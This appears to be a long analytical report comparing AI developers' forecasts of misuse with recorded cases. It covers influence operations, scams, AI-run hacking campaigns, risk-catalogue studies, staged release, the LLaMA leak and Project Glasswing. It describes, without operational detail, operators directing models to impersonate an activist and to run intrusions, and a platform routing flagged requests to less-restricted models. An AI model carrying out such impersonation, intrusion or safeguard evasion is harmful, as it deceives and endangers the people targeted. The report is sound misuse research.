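checking speed ÷ writing speed > 1 ÷ share of the model's posts that are usable

Suppose a worker earns $10 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, so each post costs $1. The same worker can check 100 machine-written posts an hour, and 20% of them are good enough to use. That gives 20 usable posts an hour at 50 cents each. If 90% were usable, each would cost about 11 cents. This calculation covers only the writing, and a propagandist still has to find people to read the posts.

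Goldstein and colleagues also had some evidence that machine-written messages could work. In one experiment, researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often, and on others the response rates were indistinguishable.

In its table of unknowns, the team wrote that no free online tool in 2022 could produce text of the best quality at scale, and it listed a free, easy-to-use model as a possible change. That change had already happened when the paper appeared in January 2023, as ChatGPT had been online for at least a month.

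More than 50 outside experts helped test GPT-4 for OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. They found that the model could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, but was less useful where accuracy mattered because it invented facts. It wrote realistic phishing emails when given background on the target. It could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code, but it was poor at building working attacks on them and no better than existing tools at breaking into a network.

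OpenAI did not list fraud separately among its twelve risks, and it put phishing under cybersecurity. It acknowledged that most of its experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the way it found them probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Bank investigators might have given more space to romance scams.

### What propagandists did with the models

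Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the fullest recent evidence, including nine influence operations. Together with OpenAI's cases, it allows a rough check of whether the seven changes that Goldstein and colleagues expected have happened.

| Expected change | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Many kinds, but no earlier count to compare them with |
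| Hired firms become more important | Several firms caught, including advertising and technology companies |
| Campaigns grow larger | Much more text from very small teams |
| Existing tactics become cheaper | Yes, including translation and rewriting |
| New tactics, such as one-to-one chatbots | At least one clear case |
| Messages become more persuasive | Some support from experiments, little from real campaigns |
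| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Mixed |

Goldstein and colleagues' forecast about hired firms has held up well. They thought developers would struggle to keep propagandists out because marketing firms also have legitimate reasons to use a language model. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French digital advertising agency, whose political line seemed to depend on who was paying. It linked a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to a technology company in Istanbul. In Kenya, someone used the same template to promote shops and to praise a government minister. A request for fifty tweets about a special offer looks much like a request for fifty about electricity prices, so a developer can learn little from the request alone.

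The clearest new tactic came from an operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had Claude study a real activist's posts and then hold live political conversations in his name with his contacts in Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the contacts realised an AI system was involved. Goldstein and colleagues had suggested personal chatbots of this kind, although they imagined various settings, including fake customer support.

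They had also expected models to make campaigns harder to detect, because investigators often caught propagandists by spotting reused text. Some operators do try to hide their use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) mentions a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people regard as a sign of machine writing. Others are still careless. Almost identical articles about central Africa, published within three minutes of each other, exposed the French agency's sites. In August 2026 OpenAI described a Russian campaign centred on a supposed research institute. It found that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere, although a model could have reworded them in minutes.

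Goldstein and colleagues thought that language models could spare propagandists the risk of hiring real writers, who might become suspicious and expose them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that a Russian operation in Latin America still recruited local people for a fake research centre, and that they apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own research.

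According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. A Russian running a radio propaganda operation in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts, score journalists' articles and recommend whom to fire. Propagandists thus use chat assistants for ordinary office work, such as reporting to managers and supervising staff, as well as for messages to the public, which the 2023 forecasts concentrated on.

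### How many people the campaigns reached

Anthropic and OpenAI use the six-category *Breakout Scale* to compare campaigns' audiences. Category 1 means that a campaign stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean that it spread further. Anthropic put one of the nine operations it reported in Category 1, three in Category 2, three in Category 3 and one in Category 4. It did not rate the ninth, in which people working for Russian state media used Claude to prepare news copy.

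Producing more text did not usually bring more readers. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most drew little visible response. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories, and Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond a set of channels devoted to the country. The operation in Category 4 had a radio station, and Anthropic found that the widest real audiences generally came through state broadcasters, which had built up their audiences long before they used Claude.

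OpenAI has reported a similar pattern, with at least one exception. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. But in October 2026 OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Latin America in Category 5, the highest rating it had given to any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny. An Iranian operation disclosed at the same time had placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Some of the evidence about the Russian campaign consists of claims its operators made in internal reports, where they had a reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

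Low ratings may also partly reflect successful monitoring, because Anthropic caught some campaigns before they had time to build an audience. A few other operations didn't need a large audience. In a campaign that Anthropic attributed to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council to be presented as coming from independent witnesses. Such testimony could matter more than a million views on social media if a few diplomats believed it.

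### The elections of 2024

Most warnings about AI propaganda had no deadline, but the 2024 elections provided a date by which to check them. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the models' ability to persuade people and spread interactive disinformation was a significant concern, given the election due the next year.

The expected flood of AI fakes did not appear. In December 2024 Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University published an analysis of 78 political uses of AI that *Wired* had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, had used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor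 and Narayanan also thought that people could have made the deceptive examples cheaply without AI, by editing a video or hiring an impersonator.

The developers' safeguards may explain part of these figures, but probably not all of them, because anyone determined to fake a candidate could have used Stable Diffusion, whose filter users could switch off. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote, and Meta reported 590,000 refusals by its own image generator. These refusals show that people wanted such pictures, though many may only have wanted a joke.

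A better objection is that machine-written text is easy to miss. Fact-checkers review only a small part of what people post, and although they can often recognise a fake photograph, a thousand machine-written comments may look like a thousand ordinary opinions. The *Wired* collection included only cases that somebody had noticed. The evidence therefore counts strongly against a wave of convincing fake videos in 2024, but less strongly against the inexpensive machine-written comments that OpenAI worried about with GPT-3.

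Propagandists kept using the models afterwards to try to influence elections. Anthropic found that a former editor at a Russian state outlet had used Claude to amplify fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary vote of September 2025. It also caught the Kenyan operator attacking the opposition well before the election due in 2027.

### Scams and the balance between kinds of misuse

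Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google studied about 200 media reports of generative AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Influencing public opinion was the most common aim, at 27% of cases, followed by making money. Most of the misusers needed little technical skill because they used features available to anyone, such as imitating a person's face or voice.

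The study's main finding about simple misuse fits the GPT-3 record, in which OpenAI found spam more common than it had expected. The ranking of aims is less certain, since journalists are more likely to report a fake politician than a fake parcel-delivery message. Developers' records come from their own investigations and show a different mix. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. That month's cases included three hacking operations and two influence operations, as well as scams and surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists four covert influence operations and two named scams in its contents. These are selections of cases, and the most common misuse differs from one to the next.

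The companies have reported many kinds of fraud. In June 2025, OpenAI described a fake-job scam in Cambodia and deceptive employment schemes. Two months later, Anthropic (2025) reported a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and services that supplied false identities. Some of these criminals sold tools to others, so one user account could contribute to many frauds.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it to carry them out. This is encouraging, and the misuse sections of the 2023 forecasts could easily overlook this benefit. But the ratio counts uses, and doesn't measure how many people each use affects. A scammer can send one message to thousands of people, while each recipient asks only about the copy they received. Attempts to identify scams are also easier to count, because a person who suspects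 a scam usually says so, while a scammer may ask only for a translation.

Surveillance deserves more attention than the early forecasts gave it. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately excluded other forms of information control from their study of influence operations, while OpenAI covered the risk that GPT-4 could help identify private individuals. By 2026 Anthropic had found people using Claude to build surveillance systems. One consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design software for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks, a job that would normally need a team of engineers.

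### Hacking warnings that came true later

For more than two years, developers' evidence suggested that warnings about AI hacking were premature. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that state-backed hackers were using language models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code, but Microsoft had seen no particularly new kind of attack. In January 2025, Google found that hackers using its Gemini models worked faster but didn't gain new abilities. In October 2025, OpenAI said its models had not given the attackers it caught any new offensive capability.

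The first serious cases date from 2025. In August Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported a campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers chose about 30 targets, had Claude do most of the work of breaking in, and succeeded against a small number. OpenAI had published its reassuring account in October. The two companies may have attracted different attackers or looked for different things, so neither account could represent the whole industry.

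By September 2026, Anthropic said that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People it suspected of belonging to the criminal group ShinyHunters took control of victims' systems or stole their data within hours of first gaining access. They broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and used AI to rebuild its tools when security products detected them.

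None of these attacks depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic argues that AI reduced the labour they required, so that one person can now run a campaign that once needed a skilled team. OpenAI made a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that GPT-4 continued a trend of "potentially lowering the cost of certain steps of a successful cyberattack". OpenAI was right about the trend, but later systems reduced the labour involved in many steps besides writing phishing emails.

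How autonomously a model acted is a poor guide to how much damage an attack did. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the stolen data, and in several of the worst cases a person directed every step.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. Anthropic's analysis is in some ways a successor to the study by Marchal and colleagues, but it uses a developer's own records instead of news stories. It covers only hacking, and only people whom Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how common hacking is among all misuse.

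GPT-4's testers accurately described the model's weaknesses, but the GPT-4 system card, like the Codex paper, did not estimate how long those weaknesses would last. Anthropic published its account of the largely autonomous campaign about 32 months after the card came out. Even the 2026 cases may be a poor guide to what comes next, because Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, which it had released with tighter restrictions.

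### Misuse that no developer reports

Companies choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in the choice. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel examples, not typical ones. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 publication to two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One criticised American data centres, and the other criticised US tariffs and was connected to a network that also seems to have spread false claims about OpenAI. The company had good reason to expose them, but it also had a commercial and political interest in showing that a foreign government was behind some of the criticism. Outsiders cannot tell which less convenient cases it left out.

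The companies' totals cannot simply be added together either, because both could count the same people. OpenAI linked one of the influence operations it found to an actor that Anthropic had also exposed, and a tip from OpenAI helped Anthropic find the Kenyan campaign. But each company sees only the part of a campaign that passes through its own models. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the campaign goes live, and then has to rely on public posts and other companies' data.

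Safeguards can also push misuse to places where no one monitors it. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave covert access to AI models to researchers in regions Anthropic does not serve. It found that the platform's developers had routed sensitive biology requests to models with looser rules, much as Latitude had done with flagged requests in AI Dungeon.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in the evidence because they leave the developer no logs. For example, a military researcher in China used Claude to help build software for planning attacks on air defences, and changed the software's default scenario to targets in Taiwan. Anthropic discovered the project and banned the accounts. The researcher was already running another model on a private network and had connected the software to it. If the researcher had used only that model, Anthropic would have had no record of the project.

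## Studies that compare many developers' warnings with recorded harms

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few well-known products, and the companies chose many of the cases. Some researchers have instead counted thousands of warnings and compared them with hundreds or thousands of recorded harms. Counting reduces the influence of any one memorable case, but the results depend heavily on whose warnings the researchers count and how they sort them.

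### What model cards warn about

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, misuse and similar subjects. They found such a section in 64,116 cards, but about 85% of these sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had not replaced the template's request to describe the risks. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained a warning.

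The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks as short phrases and sort them into seven categories. The team also sorted 869 cases from the AI Incident Database in the same way.

| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
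| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence made up another 7%. Some of the developers' warnings were too vague to help anyone prevent a crime. One model card for a video generator described the risk as "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to a romance scam, a fake video of a politician or a harmless use such as creating film extras.

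Rao and colleagues also sorted 967 risks that researchers had described in published frameworks, and 17% concerned malicious use. They conclude that developers and researchers share a blind spot, but 17% is fairly close to the 22% found among incidents, so this criticism applies much more to developers. Researchers differed more from the incidents on social, economic and environmental harm, which made up 18% of the risks they described. Rao and colleagues consider this far-sighted because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news.

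### How much the gap proves

Most people who write model cards on Hugging Face do not build the leading chat assistants. A student who trains a small model to sort restaurant reviews has no reason to warn about deepfake scams, so leaving them out is not a failure of foresight. Many developers also copy their warnings. Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates of others, perhaps because people who adapt an existing model keep its card. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, found identical ethics passages even among Hugging Face's most downloaded models. Rao and colleagues say they kept duplicates for the comparison with incidents, but they report the same 44% and 37% for their catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks, so it is unclear how much the copying affected the results.

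The comparison also doesn't link any incident to the model involved or check whether the card came before the incident. Many of the incidents happened before the cards existed. One involved a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray, which nobody would expect a language model's card to mention. The study is therefore better evidence of what developers pay attention to than of how well they predict.

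A further problem is that the shares must add up to 100%. A developer who adds ten warnings about bias to a card lowers the share of its warnings that concern fraud, although the card still warns of fraud just as clearly. One way to check how much this matters is to remove the two largest categories and recalculate the share of malicious use among what remains:

- All categories: 4% of mentions, 22% of incidents
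- Without bias and toxic content: 7% of mentions, 30% of incidents
- Without system failures either: 21% of mentions, 45% of incidents

The gap shrinks from more than fivefold to about twofold, so mentions of bias and technical faults explain much of it but not all. The number of cards supports this conclusion. If 4% of the 37,401 mentions concerned malicious use, that is about 1,500 mentions, which could have come from at most about 15% of the 9,668 cards with real warnings.

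The media's preference for surprising stories probably also exaggerates the gap between developers' warnings and recorded harms, by giving misuse too large a share of the recorded incidents. That share varies greatly between collections. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases, with incidents up to September 2026, and classed 43% of 9,001 incidents as malicious use. This is about twice the share that Rao and colleagues found in one database in January 2025. Misuse may have grown, or the databases may include different kinds of stories.

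A later study, *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025), avoided the problem of fixed totals by allowing an incident to have several labels. It found malicious use in 27.7% of 874 incidents and irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9%. Of 16 people interviewed who build software on existing models, 13 raised harmful or biased output as a concern, but only five raised malicious use. But in a survey that asked 86 other practitioners directly about malicious use, 87% rated it very or extremely important.

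Developers may therefore recognise misuse when someone mentions it but seldom think of it themselves. However, the survey is weak evidence of their priorities, because average ratings for all eight concerns fell between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5, and few people would tell a researcher that they consider crime unimportant.

### What a fair test would need

Nobody appears to have published a fair test of the leading AI companies' warnings. Such a test would start with system cards published before or at a model's release and count each predicted misuse once, even if the card mentions it several times. It would compare these predictions with incidents that happened after the release and involved that model. Coders would sort the warnings and incidents by the same rules, without knowing which developer they came from. News reports would not be enough, so the test should also use threat reports and,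 ideally, logs.

The study of securities filings by Allmendinger and colleagues comes closest, because it compares each incident with what the same company had disclosed beforehand. It leaves out companies that did not file with the US regulator. One of these is OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's owner. The study also omits most of the misuse. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the team could match to filings, largely because the company is often missing from records of misuse. The victim of a scam, for example, usually doesn't know which model wrote the message. Any test of system cards would face the same difficulty.

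The companies foresaw some kinds of harm much better than others. In 33% of incidents involving system failures, the company disclosed that type of incident neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The figure was 42% for fraud, scams and manipulation, and 98% for harms to society such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power.

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. The team estimated how many by randomly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year 1,000 times.

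| Kind of harm | Disclosed beforehand | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Harms to society | 1% | 29% |

Much of the companies' apparent success in predicting system failures could therefore come from the length of their lists. That length can't explain why they omit harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies omit these harms because they rarely cost the companies money, since a harm spread across the public seldom gives anyone grounds to sue. If so, the companies may have foreseen these harms but left them out because investors had no reason to care.

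Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta. Tesla's warnings concerned accidents with driver-assistance features, whose risks are much easier to predict than those of a platform where billions of people post whatever they like. General-purpose models are more like Meta's platform in this respect.

Disclosure has improved, with the share of incidents whose type the company never disclosed falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But this looks more like companies adopting a common list of risks than learning from their own failures. They began listing many kinds of AI risk at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release, and only 1% of the matched incidents led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved.

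### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the good and bad consequences the work could have for society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 published statements. The median length was 138 words. In about 10% of papers, researchers in effect declined to make a statement, which the rules allowed for purely theoretical work. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, so that forecast was unusually detailed for its time.

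The word "malicious" appeared 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements contained it. "Privacy" appeared 403 times and "medical" 238 times. These counts are crude, because an author can warn about fake news or surveillance without writing "malicious", but they suggest that deliberate misuse was not a standard topic.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 of the statements. Effects on efficiency appeared in 30%, bias or fairness in 24%, privacy in 19%, jobs in 6%, and effects on the media, especially misinformation, in 6%. Misuse by malicious actors was a recurring theme, but the team did not count how often it appeared. One group of researchers warned that others could use their technology for fake news, impersonation and deceit, but did not say who would do so or how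 often.

Most statements were too general to score as forecasts. About 64% identified who might be affected, but many named only a broad field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned timing, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from long-term ones. Some authors denied any harm. One team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Another argued that its method was unlikely to make misuse easier because it only improved on existing ones. OpenAI later relied on a similar comparison when it launched ChatGPT.

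Authors had little reason to put more work into their impact statements. A paper could not be rejected solely for a poor one, and most respondents to a small survey of researchers said they had spent less than two hours on theirs. For 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed negative effects. Under a later version, reproduced in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), authors must consider harm from technology that works as intended, from technology that gives wrong results, and from misuse. This list is good because it includes harm to people who follow a chatbot's bad advice as well as harm caused by scammers. But authors can satisfy the checklist by pointing to an appendix, and the discussion of harm counts towards the page limit, which leaves less room for the research.

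Neither study of the 2020 statements checked whether the predictions came true, and in 2021 it was too early to do so. Ashurst and colleagues published their full collection of statements, so researchers could now look for the uses that the more specific ones describe.

### Tools that suggest uses and harms

If developers overlook misuse mainly because nobody asks them to consider it, software that suggests possible harms could help. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two earlier tools of this kind. AHA! uses language models to generate examples of how a proposed system could harm different groups of people. While a developer writes a prompt for a new application, Farsight finds news reports of incidents related to the application and helps the developer explore possible uses, the people they might affect and the harms that might follow.

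In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate uses instead of harms. Their test case was face recognition, and they gave the model a list of 46 areas of life, such as education and social media, to stop it from repeating the best-known applications. For each use, GPT-4 had to state the purpose, who would operate the system and whom it would affect. It then sorted the uses by risk level under the EU's AI Act.

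The result was a list of 138 uses. GPT-4 labelled 8 of them unlikely, including using facial recognition to detect plant diseases. The team then asked 12 developers and 13 compliance experts to judge the list, with several people rating each use. These raters considered all of the other 130 realistic. Developers said that more than half of the 138 uses rarely came up in their work. The team searched 3 million research papers and found no mention of 16 uses, including checking the identity of asylum seekers and spotting threats in crowds for the military.

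ExploreGen can show developers uses they had not considered, but the participants classed 91 of the 130 realistic uses as already existing. Finding these in a model's training data is closer to research than to prediction. The team also checked the list for 75 uses from published articles and found 72, counting loose matches. One of the three that GPT-4 missed was smart glasses that show a stranger's name and social media activity, which could obviously be used for stalking.

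The compliance experts agreed with 94.5% of GPT-4's risk labels, but they saw each label and its justification before answering, and they agreed only moderately with each other. GPT-4 labeled 76 of the 138 uses high-risk or prohibited, but the developers, who did not see the labels, considered most uses only slightly or moderately risky for society.

For RiskLens, Tang and colleagues collected 2,034 past incidents and 10,443 AI products, then trained a system to find incidents relevant to a new product by comparing their technology, users, setting and other features. For an email marketing tool, the system returned a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the wording of descriptions returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

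GPT-4o rated RiskLens's suggestions as more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). But the team had also trained RiskLens on GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so the system had learnt to produce suggestions that GPT-4o would rate highly. The researchers' own judgments agreed with GPT-4o's in 86% of the 50 comparisons they checked, which is reassuring, though an independent panel would be better.

The team then tried RiskLens on 150 products from the 20 months after its training data ended, and GPT-4o preferred its suggestions for 128 of them (85%). So the method still finds relevant-looking incidents for newer products, but the team did not investigate whether those products later caused similar harm.

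Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to plan a risk assessment before and after using RiskLens. The participants rated their second plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending up to two hours on the problem and trying a second time.

Neither the ExploreGen study nor the RiskLens study shows that a tool can predict later uses. To test that, researchers could give a tool only information from before a certain date, have it rank likely uses or harms, and compare the ranking with what happened after that date. They would also have to compare the tool's ranking with a simple list of common harms, which might do nearly as well.

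Herdel and colleagues have some of the data for such a test. Their participants rated how likely each face recognition use was to become widespread in the near future, and compliance experts gave higher ratings than developers. Researchers could now check which group's ratings were more accurate. The developers also explained why a longer list might change little in practice. They usually work on uses that someone else has chosen, and one said that most of the people they speak to treat risk as "more of an afterthought".

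## Staged and restricted release: what a small first audience can reveal

A developer can let a limited group use a model and watch what happens, instead of trying to imagine its uses in advance. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 and DALL·E 2, and in April 2026 Anthropic did it with a model that was unusually good at breaking into software. How much a limited release achieves depends on the developer's reason for doing it.

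### Two reasons to start small

A developer may hold back a model because it expects a particular harm and wants to give other people time to prepare. For the delay to help, the developer has to be right about the harm and roughly right about how soon somebody else could cause it, and someone has to use the time. This was OpenAI's main reason for withholding the full GPT-2.

A developer may also start with a small release because it doubts that it can predict the model's uses well. It then uses each stage to learn, as OpenAI partly did with the DALL·E 2 preview. This approach doesn't require a forecast, but the developer has to monitor what people do and be willing to postpone or change the next stage if it dislikes what it finds.

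A developer may restrict a first release to give defenders time to prepare, or to learn how the public will use the model. For the first purpose, it should choose people it trusts, preferably those with vulnerabilities to fix. The second requires people who resemble the public, including its careless and dishonest members, so the good behaviour of trusted partners is poor evidence that a general release is safe.

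### From closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman had earlier been first author on OpenAI's report about GPT-2's staged release. The main tension she describes is that closed release concentrates power while open release makes risks harder to control. The developer also can't reverse a release once people have downloaded the model.

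By 2026, developers were also varying what the same model would do for different customers, so one person could get an answer to a request while another got a refusal or a reply from a weaker model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes making this a general rule. The most capable systems would be available only to people with a legitimate need, through services that check identity, log use and can withdraw access. It also proposes that nobody should build or deploy systems above a certain level of capability. The hard part is judging need, because a security tester and a criminal may want the same thing from the model.

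### What a trial of 1,000 people can miss

Suppose 1 user in 10,000 would misuse a model in some way, and a developer tests it with 1,000 randomly chosen people. There is about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) that none of them would misuse it. If 700 million people then use the model, roughly as many as used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025, about 70,000 would misuse it.

| Share of users who would do it | Chance that a trial of 1,000 contains none of them | Number among 700 million users |
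|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 7 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 700,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 70,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 7,000 |

The developer would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1-in-10,000 users. It would need about 60,000 to have the same chance of detecting one if its monitoring caught only half of them. A trial of 1,000 people with no misuse is still compatible with a true misuse rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be 2.1 million people in the larger audience.

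Vetting makes a trial that finds no misuse even less informative. If it keeps out nine in ten of the people who would misuse the model, the rate in the trial falls to 1 in 100,000 and the chance of seeing no misuse rises to 99%, but the rate among the public stays the same. A small trial is much better at revealing common uses. Sexual stories were so common in AI Dungeon that a few dozen ordinary players would probably have revealed them.

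### LLaMA leaks within about a week

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers in academia, government and industry could apply for the weights under a noncommercial licence. Meta said it was restricting access partly to prevent misuse, and it expected researchers to study problems such as bias and false statements. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan.

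People quickly found uses that had little to do with Meta's plan. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Stanford researchers turned the smallest LLaMA into a chat assistant called Alpaca for less than $600 by training it on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They soon took down their public demonstration, citing its cost and the model's false statements. Another group trained a LLaMA-based assistant, Vicuna, on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared.

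Alpaca would probably have existed without the leak, since Stanford's researchers belonged to the audience Meta had chosen. But the leak ended the restricted stage before Meta could learn much from it. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses.

Rare behaviour is more likely to appear in a larger group, which is why small trials miss it and why sharing weights even with a restricted group is risky. If each recipient has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the files, there is a 63% chance that at least one person in a group of 1,000 will do so. Later restricted programmes mostly kept the weights with the developer, so a careless partner could leak the model's findings but not its weights.

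### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could use to break into or disable a system. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos could also write *exploits* (code that takes advantage of such flaws), usually without human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) points out that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came from its general skill at reasoning about code.

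Project Glasswing gave the model to the organisations most able to fix the flaws. The 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic based this delay on a forecast that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. This is more testable than anything OpenAI published about GPT-2. Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic at the time, including Willison (2026), who reported its case for giving the software industry time to prepare in *Anthropic’s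 Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* and found it convincing.

The partners' work went largely as Anthropic had predicted, but flaws were found far faster than people could check, report and repair them. In the 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, 75 had been *patched*, or repaired, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

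Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, thinks Anthropic probably didn't anticipate this bottleneck. That is a little harsh, because the April announcement listed automating triage and patching among the subjects on which Anthropic might make recommendations. But its budget suggests that it underestimated the problem, since it offered up to 25 times as much in credits for running the model as it donated to the people who would have to deal with many of the results.

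### How far fixing kept pace

Large companies coped well. Using data from before and after the launch, Mosk compared 13 firms that had access to Mythos with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

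That fall is less impressive than it sounds, because Mosk also found that the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share exploited halves. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but it is weaker evidence that attacks became rarer, and it can't show whether customers installed the fixes. The Chinese firms also had their own AI tools, so Mosk was measuring the advantage of Mythos over those tools.

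The limited release also changed the work of independent researchers who are paid to find flaws in companies' software and who had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This shift may have been beneficial, because the model had not yet searched those other companies' code. Anthropic had not mentioned such a shift in its announcement.

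Open-source projects did much worse than the large firms. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, only 217 of them marked fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to those records since September, but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it used Anthropic's own figures.

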